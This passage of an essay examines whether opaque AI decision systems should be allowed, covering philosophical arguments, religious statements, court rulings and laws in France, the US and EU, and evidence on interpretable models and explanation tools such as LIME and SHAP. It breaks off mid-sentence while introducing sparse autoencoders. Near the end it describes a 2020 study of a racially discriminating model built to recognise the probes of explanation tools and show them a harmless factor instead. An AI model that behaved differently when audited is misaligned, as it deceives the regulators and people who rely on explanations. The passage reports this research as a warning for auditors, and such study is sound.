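The conclusion goes further than some of what Zerilli and colleagues write. They support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions and join the calls for greater transparency. They oppose demands to see a system's inner workings, because nobody expects judges to describe the workings of their brains. They prefer explanations like those people give one another, which mention the beliefs and aims behind an action.

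The comparison with judges can also help the other side. A judge who invents reasons afterwards still has to put them in writing, and a higher court can overturn the decision if those reasons don't support it. Buijsman similarly argues that others can assess a person's stated reasons even when they imperfectly reflect how the person decided. A network that outputs only a score gives an appeal court no reasons to assess.

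Even if humans and networks were equally opaque, there would be reasons to expect more from the network. A prejudiced loan officer affects only the customers of one branch, but a flawed model that every bank uses can shut the same people out everywhere. Society also has to accept human brains as they are, while a bank can choose which model to buy. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard for two kinds of situation.

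Still, the objection seriously weakens the idea that unexplained judgement is wrong in itself. Juries in England and the United States normally convict people without giving reasons, and most people don't regard every such verdict as an injustice. The open trial, the rules of evidence and the possibility of appeal seem to make the practice acceptable. Anyone who would forbid an opaque model with comparable safeguards needs to explain what the jury has that the model lacks.

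### The comparison with medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argues, in Buijsman's summary, that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, so it is unreasonable to hold AI to a higher standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Evidence that patients get better justifies these prescriptions.

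Explanations can also mislead. For a long time surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. A hospital that chose a diagnostic network it could explain over a more accurate one might therefore miss diseases for the sake of an explanation that is plausible but wrong.

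This argument is strong for diagnosis, but much of its strength comes from features of medicine that courts and lending lack. Doctors and patients usually want the same outcome, while a borrower's interests may conflict with the bank's. A patient can turn down a drug, but a defendant can't turn down a risk score. Doctors can also check a treatment by seeing who recovers, while a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Finally, drug trials justify a drug for particular conditions, so the comparison doesn't support using a network that nobody has tested on the task at hand.

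### Accuracy and the right of appeal

Some philosophers would stop judging AI systems by whether they can be explained. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor suggests that it may be impossible to extract the kind of explanation that a right to explanation demands, and that people should judge systems by their outcomes instead.

Buijsman accepts this test for the sake of argument but denies that accurate software is enough to pass it, because the outcome also depends on its users. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, while people without help were right 55.5% of the time, mainly because participants kept their first answer in 72% of disagreements with the system. Dell'Acqua (2022) found the opposite problem when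 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

These experiments show that an accurate system can fail to improve decisions, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman reports that the usual kinds of explanation, such as a list of the features that mattered most in a case, have made little or no difference to how well people use AI. Explanations designed to make a particular answer easier to check did better, though he could cite only a few such studies. An institution that wants better outcomes would learn more from testing its staff and software together than from demanding every kind of explanation.

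A right of appeal may not be an adequate substitute for an explanation. An appeal is worth little if an official merely confirms the network's score. Vredenburgh notes that people who don't know why they lost may not realise they have grounds to appeal. She adds that an explanation is also useless to someone refused state benefits if there is no process for overturning the decision.

Buijsman proposes leaving decisions that need reasons to people who can give them. In one health insurer's system, AI scores each claim and the company automatically pays those with high scores. An employee judges the rest without seeing any AI output, so every refusal comes from a person who can explain it. In another example, software suggests which tests to run on a patient who may have sepsis, and doctors base the diagnosis on the test results. In a Swedish breast cancer trial, a radiologist and an AI system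 examined each scan independently, and either could send the patient for further tests.

These arrangements meet most of Vredenburgh's demands while the models remain opaque. Buijsman concludes that the moral arguments justify limiting the role of opaque AI, especially where people only check its answers, but not banning it entirely. The insurer's method works best when a favourable decision hurts nobody else. If a company used a network to fast-track candidates for ten jobs, every unexplained acceptance would reduce the chances of those still waiting. An unexplained release on parole could also put others at risk. For decisions like these, a person would have to judge every case, or at least be able to justify the model's choices.

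### Religious teaching on opacity

Vredenburgh's complaint is that people lack reasons they can use. The main religious texts on AI are more concerned that nobody may be answerable for a decision. The most authoritative Catholic statement is an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, which the Pope signed in May 2026. In it, Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, discusses responsibility and transparency in paragraphs 102 to 111. One can set out the reasoning like this:

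1. Someone must be answerable when an institution judges a person.
2. Opacity makes it hard to establish who is responsible for what an AI system does.
3. It is an injustice to judge people when no one is answerable.
4. Society must therefore keep AI accountable through law and oversight, and may have a duty to develop it more slowly.

In these paragraphs, Leo calls for accountability, law and oversight, but not a ban on opaque systems. He also wants society to manage data as a common good, a demand that would still apply if every model were interpretable.

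People can be held responsible for an AI system's decisions even when nobody can explain them. If a network refuses a loan for reasons nobody can determine, it is still clear which bank chose to use the network. A legislature can make the bank liable for every refusal and require it to name the manager in charge. This would address much of the Pope's concern.

Holding a manager responsible might not go far enough, because a manager can be answerable on paper and have no real control. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study would have been responsible for their choices, yet those with the better software examined the candidates less closely. Responsibility means little unless the person who holds it has the time, information and authority to overrule the system. If nobody in some setting could have all three, the argument would support keeping opaque AI out of that setting.

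A duty to go slowly also depends on how much harm waiting would do. It is easier to defend for a system that ranks welfare claimants than for one that finds cancers doctors miss, because people could die if the second is delayed. The duty is a better reason for a legal pause or a licence than for a permanent ban.

An earlier Vatican document, *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), observed that very deep neural networks make it hard to understand how a system reached a solution, and so to decide who is responsible when something goes wrong. It held human decision-makers ultimately responsible. Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit, writes in *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* (2026) that the document also called for regulatory decisions at several levels of society and warned against lethal autonomous weapons. He adds that the encyclical carries more authority because *Antiqua et Nova* came from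 Vatican departments.

The *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, which the Pontifical Academy for Life launched in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and others, comes closest to a general rule against opacity. Its transparency principle states that "in principle, AI systems must be explainable". A strict reading would rule out most neural networks, but the pledge is voluntary, and its first signatories included companies that sell such networks and evidently read it more loosely.

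Support for the pledge extends beyond Christianity. In January 2023 Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, and the Muslim scholar Abdallah bin Bayyah, who heads the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, joined it. By signing, they committed to the same principle of transparency, but this doesn't show that Jewish or Islamic teaching as a whole requires it.

American evangelicals took a different approach in *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* (2019), published by the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention. The signatories accept AI as an aid to moral decisions but deny that humans can hand over their moral responsibility to it, since God will judge only people for what they and their tools do. On this view, a judge who follows an opaque system's recommendation remains fully accountable for the sentence. That could give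 the judge a reason to refuse to use the system, but the statement includes no call for the state to forbid it.

None of these religious texts calls for a ban on AI because it is opaque. A believer could make a stricter argument, for instance that only a human being, made in the image of God, may pass judgement on another. But this would forbid all automated judgement, however easy to understand, including the lender's published three-term formula, so it isn't an argument about opacity.

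### Can a state legislate on religious reasons?

Many political philosophers, most famously John Rawls, hold that a law, at least on fundamental matters, needs a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept. A ban based only on a doctrine about God would fail this test, because citizens of other faiths or none have no reason to accept the doctrine. Critics such as Nicholas Wolterstorff object that the test unfairly requires religious citizens to set aside what they regard as their best reasons. States with an official religion may not recognise the test.

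Most of what the religious texts ask for can also be justified without religion. A person doesn't need to believe in God to think that someone should answer for a refused benefit or a prison sentence, and Vredenburgh and Danaher make similar demands without relying on theology. Leo addresses the encyclical to all people as well as to Catholics, and he calls for regulation that upholds justice and curbs the distorting effects of technological power. A parliament could justify rules on liability and human oversight on secular grounds alone, even if many of its members voted for them out of faith.

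In *McGowan v. Maryland* (1961), the US Supreme Court upheld laws that closed most shops on Sundays, rejecting the claim that they established religion. The laws had begun as support for Christian worship, but the court found that they now served the secular purpose of a common day of rest. A law on opaque AI could survive the same challenge if its supporters showed that it protected people from decisions they couldn't contest.

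A religious community that wants a stricter rule can also adopt one for itself. A Catholic hospital, for example, could refuse to let an opaque system decide which patients get an intensive care bed, without first persuading the rest of the country. It would still owe its patients an answer to London's objection if the rejected system would have saved more of them.

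## Which laws already restrict opaque decisions?

Several legislatures and courts have already limited the decisions that institutions may make with systems they cannot or will not explain. Most of these rules require an institution to explain its decisions but let it choose the model. A French ruling comes close to banning public agencies from using opaque systems.

### Automatic decisions by French agencies

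In 2018 the French parliament passed a bill that let public agencies decide individual cases by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged it before the Constitutional Council, which reviews bills before they become law. They argued that a self-learning algorithm could change the rules it applied, so neither the agency nor the public would know the basis of a decision.

The Council upheld the bill in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, but only because it read strict conditions into it:

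1. The agency must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and, if they ask, describe its main features. If it can't do this without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
2. People can appeal to the agency, which must then look at the case again without relying only on the algorithm. They can also go to court, where a judge can demand the algorithm's characteristics.
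3. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion or ethnic origin.
4. The agency must control the algorithm well enough to explain to each person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it handled their case.

The Council concluded that the last condition bans agencies from basing a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency checking and approving the changes. Together, the conditions cover both secrecy and complexity.

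The part about self-revision covers few neural networks, because most stop learning before anyone uses them. An agency could also approve each update. The duty to explain is a bigger obstacle because it also applies to networks with fixed weights. An amendment in almost the same words was meant to prevent automatic decisions by algorithms that officials can't explain, such as deep learning, according to a note the Assemblée nationale published with it. The Council also assumed that the agency would set the algorithm's rules and criteria in advance, but nobody at an agency writes the rules inside a trained network. On a strict reading, a French welfare office couldn't let a large network reject claims by itself, even if the office published every weight.

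A French agency could still let an official make the final decision with a neural network's advice, because France's ban covers only decisions based on the algorithm alone. French courts and legal scholars have since questioned how much humans contribute to decisions that agencies describe as partly automated.

### Secret scores in American courts

American challenges to secret scoring have mostly relied on the constitutional right to due process, and courts have disagreed about what it requires. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report from COMPAS, the secret commercial score that Rudin criticised, rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the report when refusing probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because its owner would not reveal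 how it weighted the factors.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a defendant's challenge to the use of a risk score in his sentencing. It said that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that include the score must also warn judges that the company that makes it keeps the weighting secret. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

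That same year a federal court in Texas was more sympathetic to Houston's teachers. Their school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS treated its method as a trade secret. The teachers' expert, who had limited access, could not reproduce the scores, and the district did not check them itself. The district was also reluctant to fix mistakes, because correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

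The court ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. It did not order SAS to publish the software. It reasoned that if a public agency's policy of using a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the agency should drop the policy and the company can keep the algorithm secret.

The two results are partly compatible, because a teacher could lose their job over a Houston score, while the Wisconsin judge was supposed to have independent grounds for the sentence. But the courts disagreed about what a person needs to check. The Texas court's approach is better on this point, because a program can get every fact about someone right and still calculate the wrong score, and Loomis had no way to find such an error.

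Neither case was about complexity. SAS would have met the Texas court's main objection by giving the teachers' expert everything needed to check the scores, even if the scores had come from an enormous neural network and remained unexplained.

The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) limits secrecy in tools that estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or endanger the community, when courts use them to set bail or conditions of release. The public may inspect, audit and test the records behind such a tool, including the data its builder used. Defendants may see all the calculations behind their own scores, and no builder or user can invoke trade secrets to keep the records out of a court case. The final version passed both chambers without a vote against it, according to the legislature's record, and took effect on 1 July 2019.

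Idaho's law on pretrial risk assessments contains no fine or licence, but it requires disclosure, which in practice bars a vendor that insists on secrecy. The campaign group EPIC, in *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), described the law as promoting “explainability”, but the text requires only access. A court could use a network with seven billion weights if the builder opened its records. A defendant who exercised the right to see “all calculations” would then receive billions of multiplications but no reason for the score.

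### A refused phone contract in Austria

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids decisions based solely on automated processing, including many by private companies, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The ban applies whether or not the system is opaque, so without an exception it would cover the invented lender's three-term formula as well as its network.

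Article 15 is the more important provision for opacity. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in a case about a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

The operator refused the contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated the customer as not creditworthy. When the customer, known as CK, asked for an explanation, the company gave her a score that showed very good credit and said only that it had given certain social and demographic data “equal weighting”. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this wasn't enough, and the dispute over what else the company had to disclose eventually reached the EU's highest court.

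In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this, and the company couldn't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. The court's approach differed from that of an expert appointed by a court in Vienna, who wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula and the value it gave her for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation.

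The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. The lender could do this easily with its formula, under which the applicant scored 480 and needed 520. Any one of these changes would have been enough:

- $20,000 more income (40 extra points)
- one missed payment fewer (40 extra points)
- eight more years at the same address (40 extra points)

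All three statements are true, but they give the applicant different ideas of what went wrong. A lender that mentions only income can avoid discussing whether its rule on addresses is fair to renters. The problem is worse with the network, because the lender may have a huge number of such changes to choose from. None of them is a general rule, so reporting one may not fully describe the principles that the network “actually applied”.

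The ruling therefore covers both secrecy and complexity, but it does not ban neural networks. If a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges ruled that EU law does not allow Austria's law, which generally denied access in such cases. Inspection helps with secrecy but does not make a network easier to understand. Companies that violate these rights can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

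Companies can't necessarily avoid the rules on automated decisions by having one calculate the score and another make the decision. The court had already ruled in its 2023 SCHUFA case that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company “draws strongly” on it, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

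American lenders have a narrower duty, but it applies whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they must either give refused applicants the main, specific reasons for the refusal or tell them they can ask for those reasons. Saying that an applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is in charge of the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored, and it may not leave out a main one. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. A European-style account of what would have changed the result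 is more useful.

The commentary suggests choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people, on average, got 90 points for income, lost 80 for missed payments and got 10 for their address. The refused applicant got 80 for income, lost 120 for missed payments and got 20 for address. The applicant was 40 points worse on missed payments and 10 worse on income, but 10 better on address. The lender would give "missed payments" as the main reason and perhaps add "income".

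A neural network doesn't award separate points for each factor, so the lender must use an after-the-fact explanation to estimate which ones mattered. The commentary allows other methods if they give substantially similar results, but a network has no points to check those results against. The rule addresses secrecy only slightly, since a lender can keep its formula and weighting confidential. It also addresses complexity, because a lender can't comply unless it can identify the real main reasons for its decision.

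In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB said that a lender could not excuse itself by saying its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one on how to use its sample forms. They were among 67 documents that it withdrew during a review. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final.

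The withdrawal removed a clear warning to lenders but left in place their duty to give reasons, and the commentary has no exception for complex models. The bureau also rewrote parts of Regulation B in April 2026, but the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not list that duty among the core changes.

One of those changes does make the reasons less useful. Until 21 July 2026, Regulation B recognised claims that an apparently neutral factor harmed a protected group, even if the lender had not intended this. An applicant refused a car loan or credit card for “length of residence” is now less likely to succeed with a complaint based on that reason. Claims of unintended harm remain possible for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, according to Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*,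 and the change doesn't affect state laws.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. These duties would help someone whose file wrongly lists a missed payment more than someone whose data are accurate but who can't see how the AI combined them. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), so they can affect people long after a bank has approved their loan.

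### The EU AI Act's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act applies to a list of high-risk uses that includes credit scoring, hiring and law enforcement, as well as to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. (Its rules for general-purpose models are separate.) Three of its articles concern opacity:

- Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. They must also supply instructions that cover its accuracy and known risks.
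- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, and override or stop it.
- Article 86 lets people affected by certain high-risk decisions ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes further than the GDPR by also covering decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. A bank therefore couldn't avoid it by having an employee approve each loan refusal. But the article covers only listed high-risk uses, and only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right to an explanation.

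Grady had feared that a strict duty to make outputs interpretable would ban neural networks. The Act's final wording requires only that systems be “sufficiently transparent” and refers to the interpretation tools that are available, so it does not ban neural networks outright, but how many it permits is uncertain. Pavlidis (2024) observed in *Unlocking the Black Box* that regulators still had to work out which explanation techniques the Act would require. If they accepted any plausible after-the-fact explanation, little would change, but if they insisted on an accurate account of how a system produced its output, they might exclude many networks.

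These duties to disclose and explain cover both secrecy and complexity, and breaking the main high-risk obligations carries fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. They are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so it is unlikely to help many people before then.

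### Injured by a product that nobody can explain

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with opacity after a product has caused harm. It applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defect even if it was not careless. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is harder when the system is opaque.

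Suppose that in 2027 a woman with diabetes buys an insulin pump that uses a neural network to choose her doses. One night the pump gives her a dose that is within the range her doctor set but much too high for her blood sugar. She collapses and breaks her wrist.

1. She proves the damage with hospital records.
2. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, so the court orders the manufacturer to disclose its relevant records. If it refused, the court would presume that the pump was defective.
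3. The manufacturer discloses the pump's logs, the test results and the network's weights. Her expert confirms that the network chose the dose but can't work out why, or whether the same fault would affect other users.
4. She argues that technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. She doesn't have to explain how the network works to show this.
5. She also has to show that a defect probably caused her injury. The logs record a correct blood sugar reading, her doctor rules out other causes, and several people with the same pump have had similar overdoses.
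6. The court must then presume what she couldn't prove. The manufacturer can still win by proving, for instance, that she had taken another drug that caused her to collapse.

If she had shown only that the network was opaque, she would have lost at the fifth step, because the presumption doesn't make opaque products illegal or defective in themselves. It deals with complexity, unlike the order to disclose, which deals with secrecy. The presumption moves some of the burden of not understanding a product from the injured person to the manufacturer, which gives manufacturers a reason to choose models they can defend in court.

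Opacity could sometimes help the manufacturer too. In most cases, the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. It is unclear how courts will apply this defence to networks whose workings nobody understood.

The directive also leaves out most of the decisions that concern critics of opaque scoring. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data, but a refused loan or discrimination is not enough for a claim. Developers who supply free and open-source software outside commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds it into a product can still be liable for that product.

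Suppose an institution covered by each rule uses either a secret points formula or a neural network whose weights are public but whose outputs nobody can explain.

| Rule | Kind of rule | Secret points formula | Published but unexplained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| French ruling on automatic decisions by agencies | Ban unless the agency meets the conditions | Illegal if it must stay secret | Illegal on a strict reading |
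| Idaho law on pretrial tools | Duty to disclose | The builder must open its records | Allowed |
| GDPR on automatic decisions | Duty to explain, with fines | Allowed with an explanation | Allowed if the company can give a true and simple account |
| US rules on refusing credit | Duty to give reasons | Allowed if the lender names the main factors | Allowed if the lender can identify the main factors |
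| AI Act on high-risk uses, once in force | Duties on design and explanation, with fines | Allowed with instructions, oversight and an explanation | Depends on how strictly regulators read “transparent” |
| Product Liability Directive, after an injury | Liability | The court can order disclosure | The court may have to presume a defect |

### Have the laws changed practice?

The evidence consists mostly of individual cases, and the Houston lawsuit produced the clearest change. The school district settled in October 2017, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on their scores while the teachers had no way to verify them. It also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. The district settled because it risked losing at trial, and it did so without anyone publishing or explaining the software.

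After the Austrian court's final decision in 2019, the company gave CK no further information, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought the company had done enough. More than five years later, the EU court sent the case back to Vienna with its interpretation of the law. Few people would fight that long over a €10-a-month phone contract, so companies may face little pressure from individual customers unless regulators act on customers' behalf.

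Idaho courts have moved to simpler tools, but the state's 2019 disclosure law may not be the reason. Since January 2025, the Idaho Supreme Court's *In Re* (2024), an order on pretrial risk assessment, has allowed judges to consider only tools that the court has approved. It approved two, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment and the Public Safety Assessment. Both add up points for a short list of published factors, so they suit the disclosure law. However, the order justifies the choice by citing national studies of how well the tools work, and it doesn't mention the law.

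The order is effectively a government licence that depends on whether a tool predicts accurately. Courts have until January 2030 to have the two tools validated on local cases. Until then, a defendant in Boise may be scored by a tool that nobody has tested on people in Idaho, though the defendant can inspect every point in the score.

American lenders have had to give reasons for denying credit since the 1970s, but they have still adopted increasingly complex scoring models, so the requirement evidently doesn't work as a ban. It is harder to establish whether the reasons they give are the real ones, because checking them would require knowing what the model did.

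## Can anyone show that a model is understood well enough?

Officials need a test to tell whether a lender's stated reasons are the real ones, or which models are too opaque to allow. Some useful systems have to pass it and others have to fail, because a test that every large network fails would amount to a ban on large networks. Nobody has such a test for chatbots. Officials could use one today for models that work on spreadsheets, although it measures accuracy more than understanding.

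### Simple models on spreadsheet data

Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes exempts tasks where no interpretable model is as accurate, so its effect depends on how common those tasks are. Most comparisons of the two kinds of model use a score called AUC. For a model that predicts loan defaults, the AUC is the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who defaulted than to a randomly chosen person who didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

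The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a common choice of interpretable model. For each factor, it learns a curve that shows how many points each value adds or takes away. It also learns a grid of points for some pairs of factors. The total is the sum of these points, so a person can read off what every factor contributed.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used ten models to identify people who had had a heart attack among 442,067 respondents to a US health survey. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) scored 0.843, and the other nine models scored between 0.840 and 0.844. The best model, a large pretrained network, ordered one more pair of people correctly per 1,000 pairs than the EBM did. It took 19 minutes to make predictions for 88,413 people, while the EBM took a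 tenth of a second.

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of model. All ten models scored about 0.89 when the data included whether a doctor had diagnosed angina or the person had had a chest scan. Those facts mostly show that someone has already found the heart trouble, so they are of little use for screening. Without them, every model's score fell by about 0.05, which is fifty times the gap between the EBM and the best network.

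Results vary more across other tasks. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) ranked 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets. The table shows three of its results below the heart attack result.

| Task | Measure | EBM | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past heart attack | AUC (higher is better) | 0.843 | 0.844 |
| Credit-card default | AUC (higher is better) | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Airline passenger satisfaction | AUC (higher is better) | 0.986 | 0.996 |
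| Noise from a wing section | Typical error in decibels (lower is better) | 1.94 | 1.07 |

Overall, the EBM finished in the middle of the ranking, with a score of 1,292 against the leader's 1,569. Erickson and colleagues used a chess-style rating, and a gap that size means the leader should beat the EBM on about five datasets in six. But the rating doesn't reflect the size of a win, so a lead of 0.004 on credit-card default counts as much as nearly halving the error on wing noise. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report on a newer pretrained network, the top ten are now all either pretrained networks or automated systems that tune and combine many models.

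In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), by contrast, the EBM had the highest average AUC on 40 datasets, at 0.919 against 0.917 for each of two popular black-box models. Its lead was clearest on artificial data, and the comparison left out pretrained networks. Two interpretable models that were more compact scored 0.911 and 0.905. Making a model easier to read can therefore reduce its accuracy somewhat, and somebody has to decide whether a model with dozens of curves is simple enough.

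For bail, *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020), which Rudin co-wrote, reports that several interpretable models predicted reoffending in Florida and Kentucky as well as black boxes. The interpretable models were also more accurate than COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, which is one of the two tools Idaho's courts now use. For loans, Rudin cites a 2018 competition in which the organisers asked for a black box and an explanation of it, because they didn't think an accurate interpretable model was possible. Newer algorithms have since produced models that fit on an index card and match deep learning on the same data.

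### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin's explanation for these near-ties is that many different models are often about equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The "Rashomon set" for some data contains every model that comes within a small margin of the best one:

error of the model ≤ error of the best model + margin

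*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) argues that noise makes this set large. Suppose the invented lender has 100 applicants with almost identical files, and 15 of them will default because of illnesses, divorces and lost jobs that no file could predict. A network with seven billion weights can't predict which 15 any better than a short formula can. If it fits such defaults in the old data, it learns accidents and does worse on new applicants. The lender's analysts therefore have to limit the model's complexity, and many of the models that remain are about equally good. Simple functions can closely imitate many complicated ones, so a large enough set probably includes a simple model.

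Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac, had seen this happen. He told Breiman that all his models with 27 to 36 factors performed equally well, and that a scorecard slightly beat a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman thought it was an exception.

The argument depends on noise in the data, and images and language have much less of it. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a more complex model can keep improving until it is almost always right. The table suggests that the same thing happens with some tabular data. Whether a customer defaults depends partly on luck, but a wing section in a wind tunnel makes much the same sound every time, and the EBM does worst on the wind-tunnel data.

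People can sometimes avoid this problem by simplifying the data first. Rudin's group built a score called 2HELPS2B, which neurologists use to estimate a critically ill patient's risk of seizures. It adds up points for a few features in a recording of the patient's brain activity, and Rudin says that no black box built from the same data is more accurate. But the neurologists identify those features themselves, so the score doesn't replace their expert reading of the recording.

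A model can also be too simple. Logistic regression scored 0.745 at predicting credit-card default, while the EBM scored 0.784. Logistic regression typically fits a straight line to each factor instead of a curve. A bank that compared its network only with a formula like the invented lender's could wrongly conclude that it needed the network.

The theory also doesn't guarantee a simple model for a particular task. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), another paper that Rudin co-wrote, gives conditions under which one must exist, but describes proving this in practice as a hard problem, so usually somebody has to search for one. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tried 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, they found no stable ranking of the methods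 and couldn't tell from the data which would perform best, so a lender would have to try several.

According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a small change to the data or the algorithm can produce a completely different model that is just as accurate. Two lenders with equally good formulas could therefore disagree about the same applicant. Each could honestly state its reasons, but neither could say that the evidence required them.

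### Explanations added afterwards

A lender that keeps its network can use a separate method to explain the decisions. One of the most common, LIME, works like this:

1. Make many altered copies of the refused applicant's file, with a different income here and a missed payment more or less there.
2. Run the network on every copy.
3. Fit a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies that are most like the real file.
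4. Report the factors with the largest effects in that formula.

LIME can give different explanations for the same refusal by the same network, depending on how the copies differ from the original. Suppose the network refuses anyone who has missed at least three payments and earns less than $50,000, and the applicant has missed three and earns $40,000. If the copies vary income by only up to $5,000, income never changes the result, and LIME attributes the refusal to the missed payments alone. If they vary it by up to $20,000, some copies pass because of their income, and LIME reports both factors.

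Another popular method, SHAP, takes the difference between the applicant's score and the average score and divides it among the factors. Each factor's share is how much the score changes, on average, when SHAP takes that factor into account.

To check how accurate such explanations are, Bin Tareaf and colleagues ran SHAP and LIME on their EBM, whose curves show exactly how much each factor matters. With 500 samples, a version of SHAP put roughly 93% of pairs of factors in the same order as the EBM. LIME ordered about 81% of pairs correctly, regardless of the number of samples, and its top ten factors included only about six of the true top ten.

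Rudin told the Senate that neither method deserves trust, a judgement that fits LIME's results better than SHAP's. The experiment compared rankings for the whole population, so it doesn't show how often one applicant would get a wrong reason. The comparison is also inexact for LIME, because LIME estimates how the score responds to changes, which is not quite what the EBM's own ranking measures.

Dishonest sellers are a bigger problem for regulators. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that judged real defendants by their race. It recognised the artificial copies that these methods create and judged those by a harmless factor. LIME then gave the harmless factor as the main reason for the model's decisions. A seller could easily use the same trick to fool an official who accepted such explanations as proof.

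### Looking inside a language model

Nobody expects a points formula to replace a chatbot, so researchers try to understand the chatbot's network. They began with single neurons, units that each compute one number. In image models, some neurons respond to recognisable things such as wheels or cars. In language models, most respond to unrelated words and ideas, because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

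To separate the jumble, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It learns to rebuild the first network's internal numbers from a very long list of patterns, known as features, using only a few at a time:

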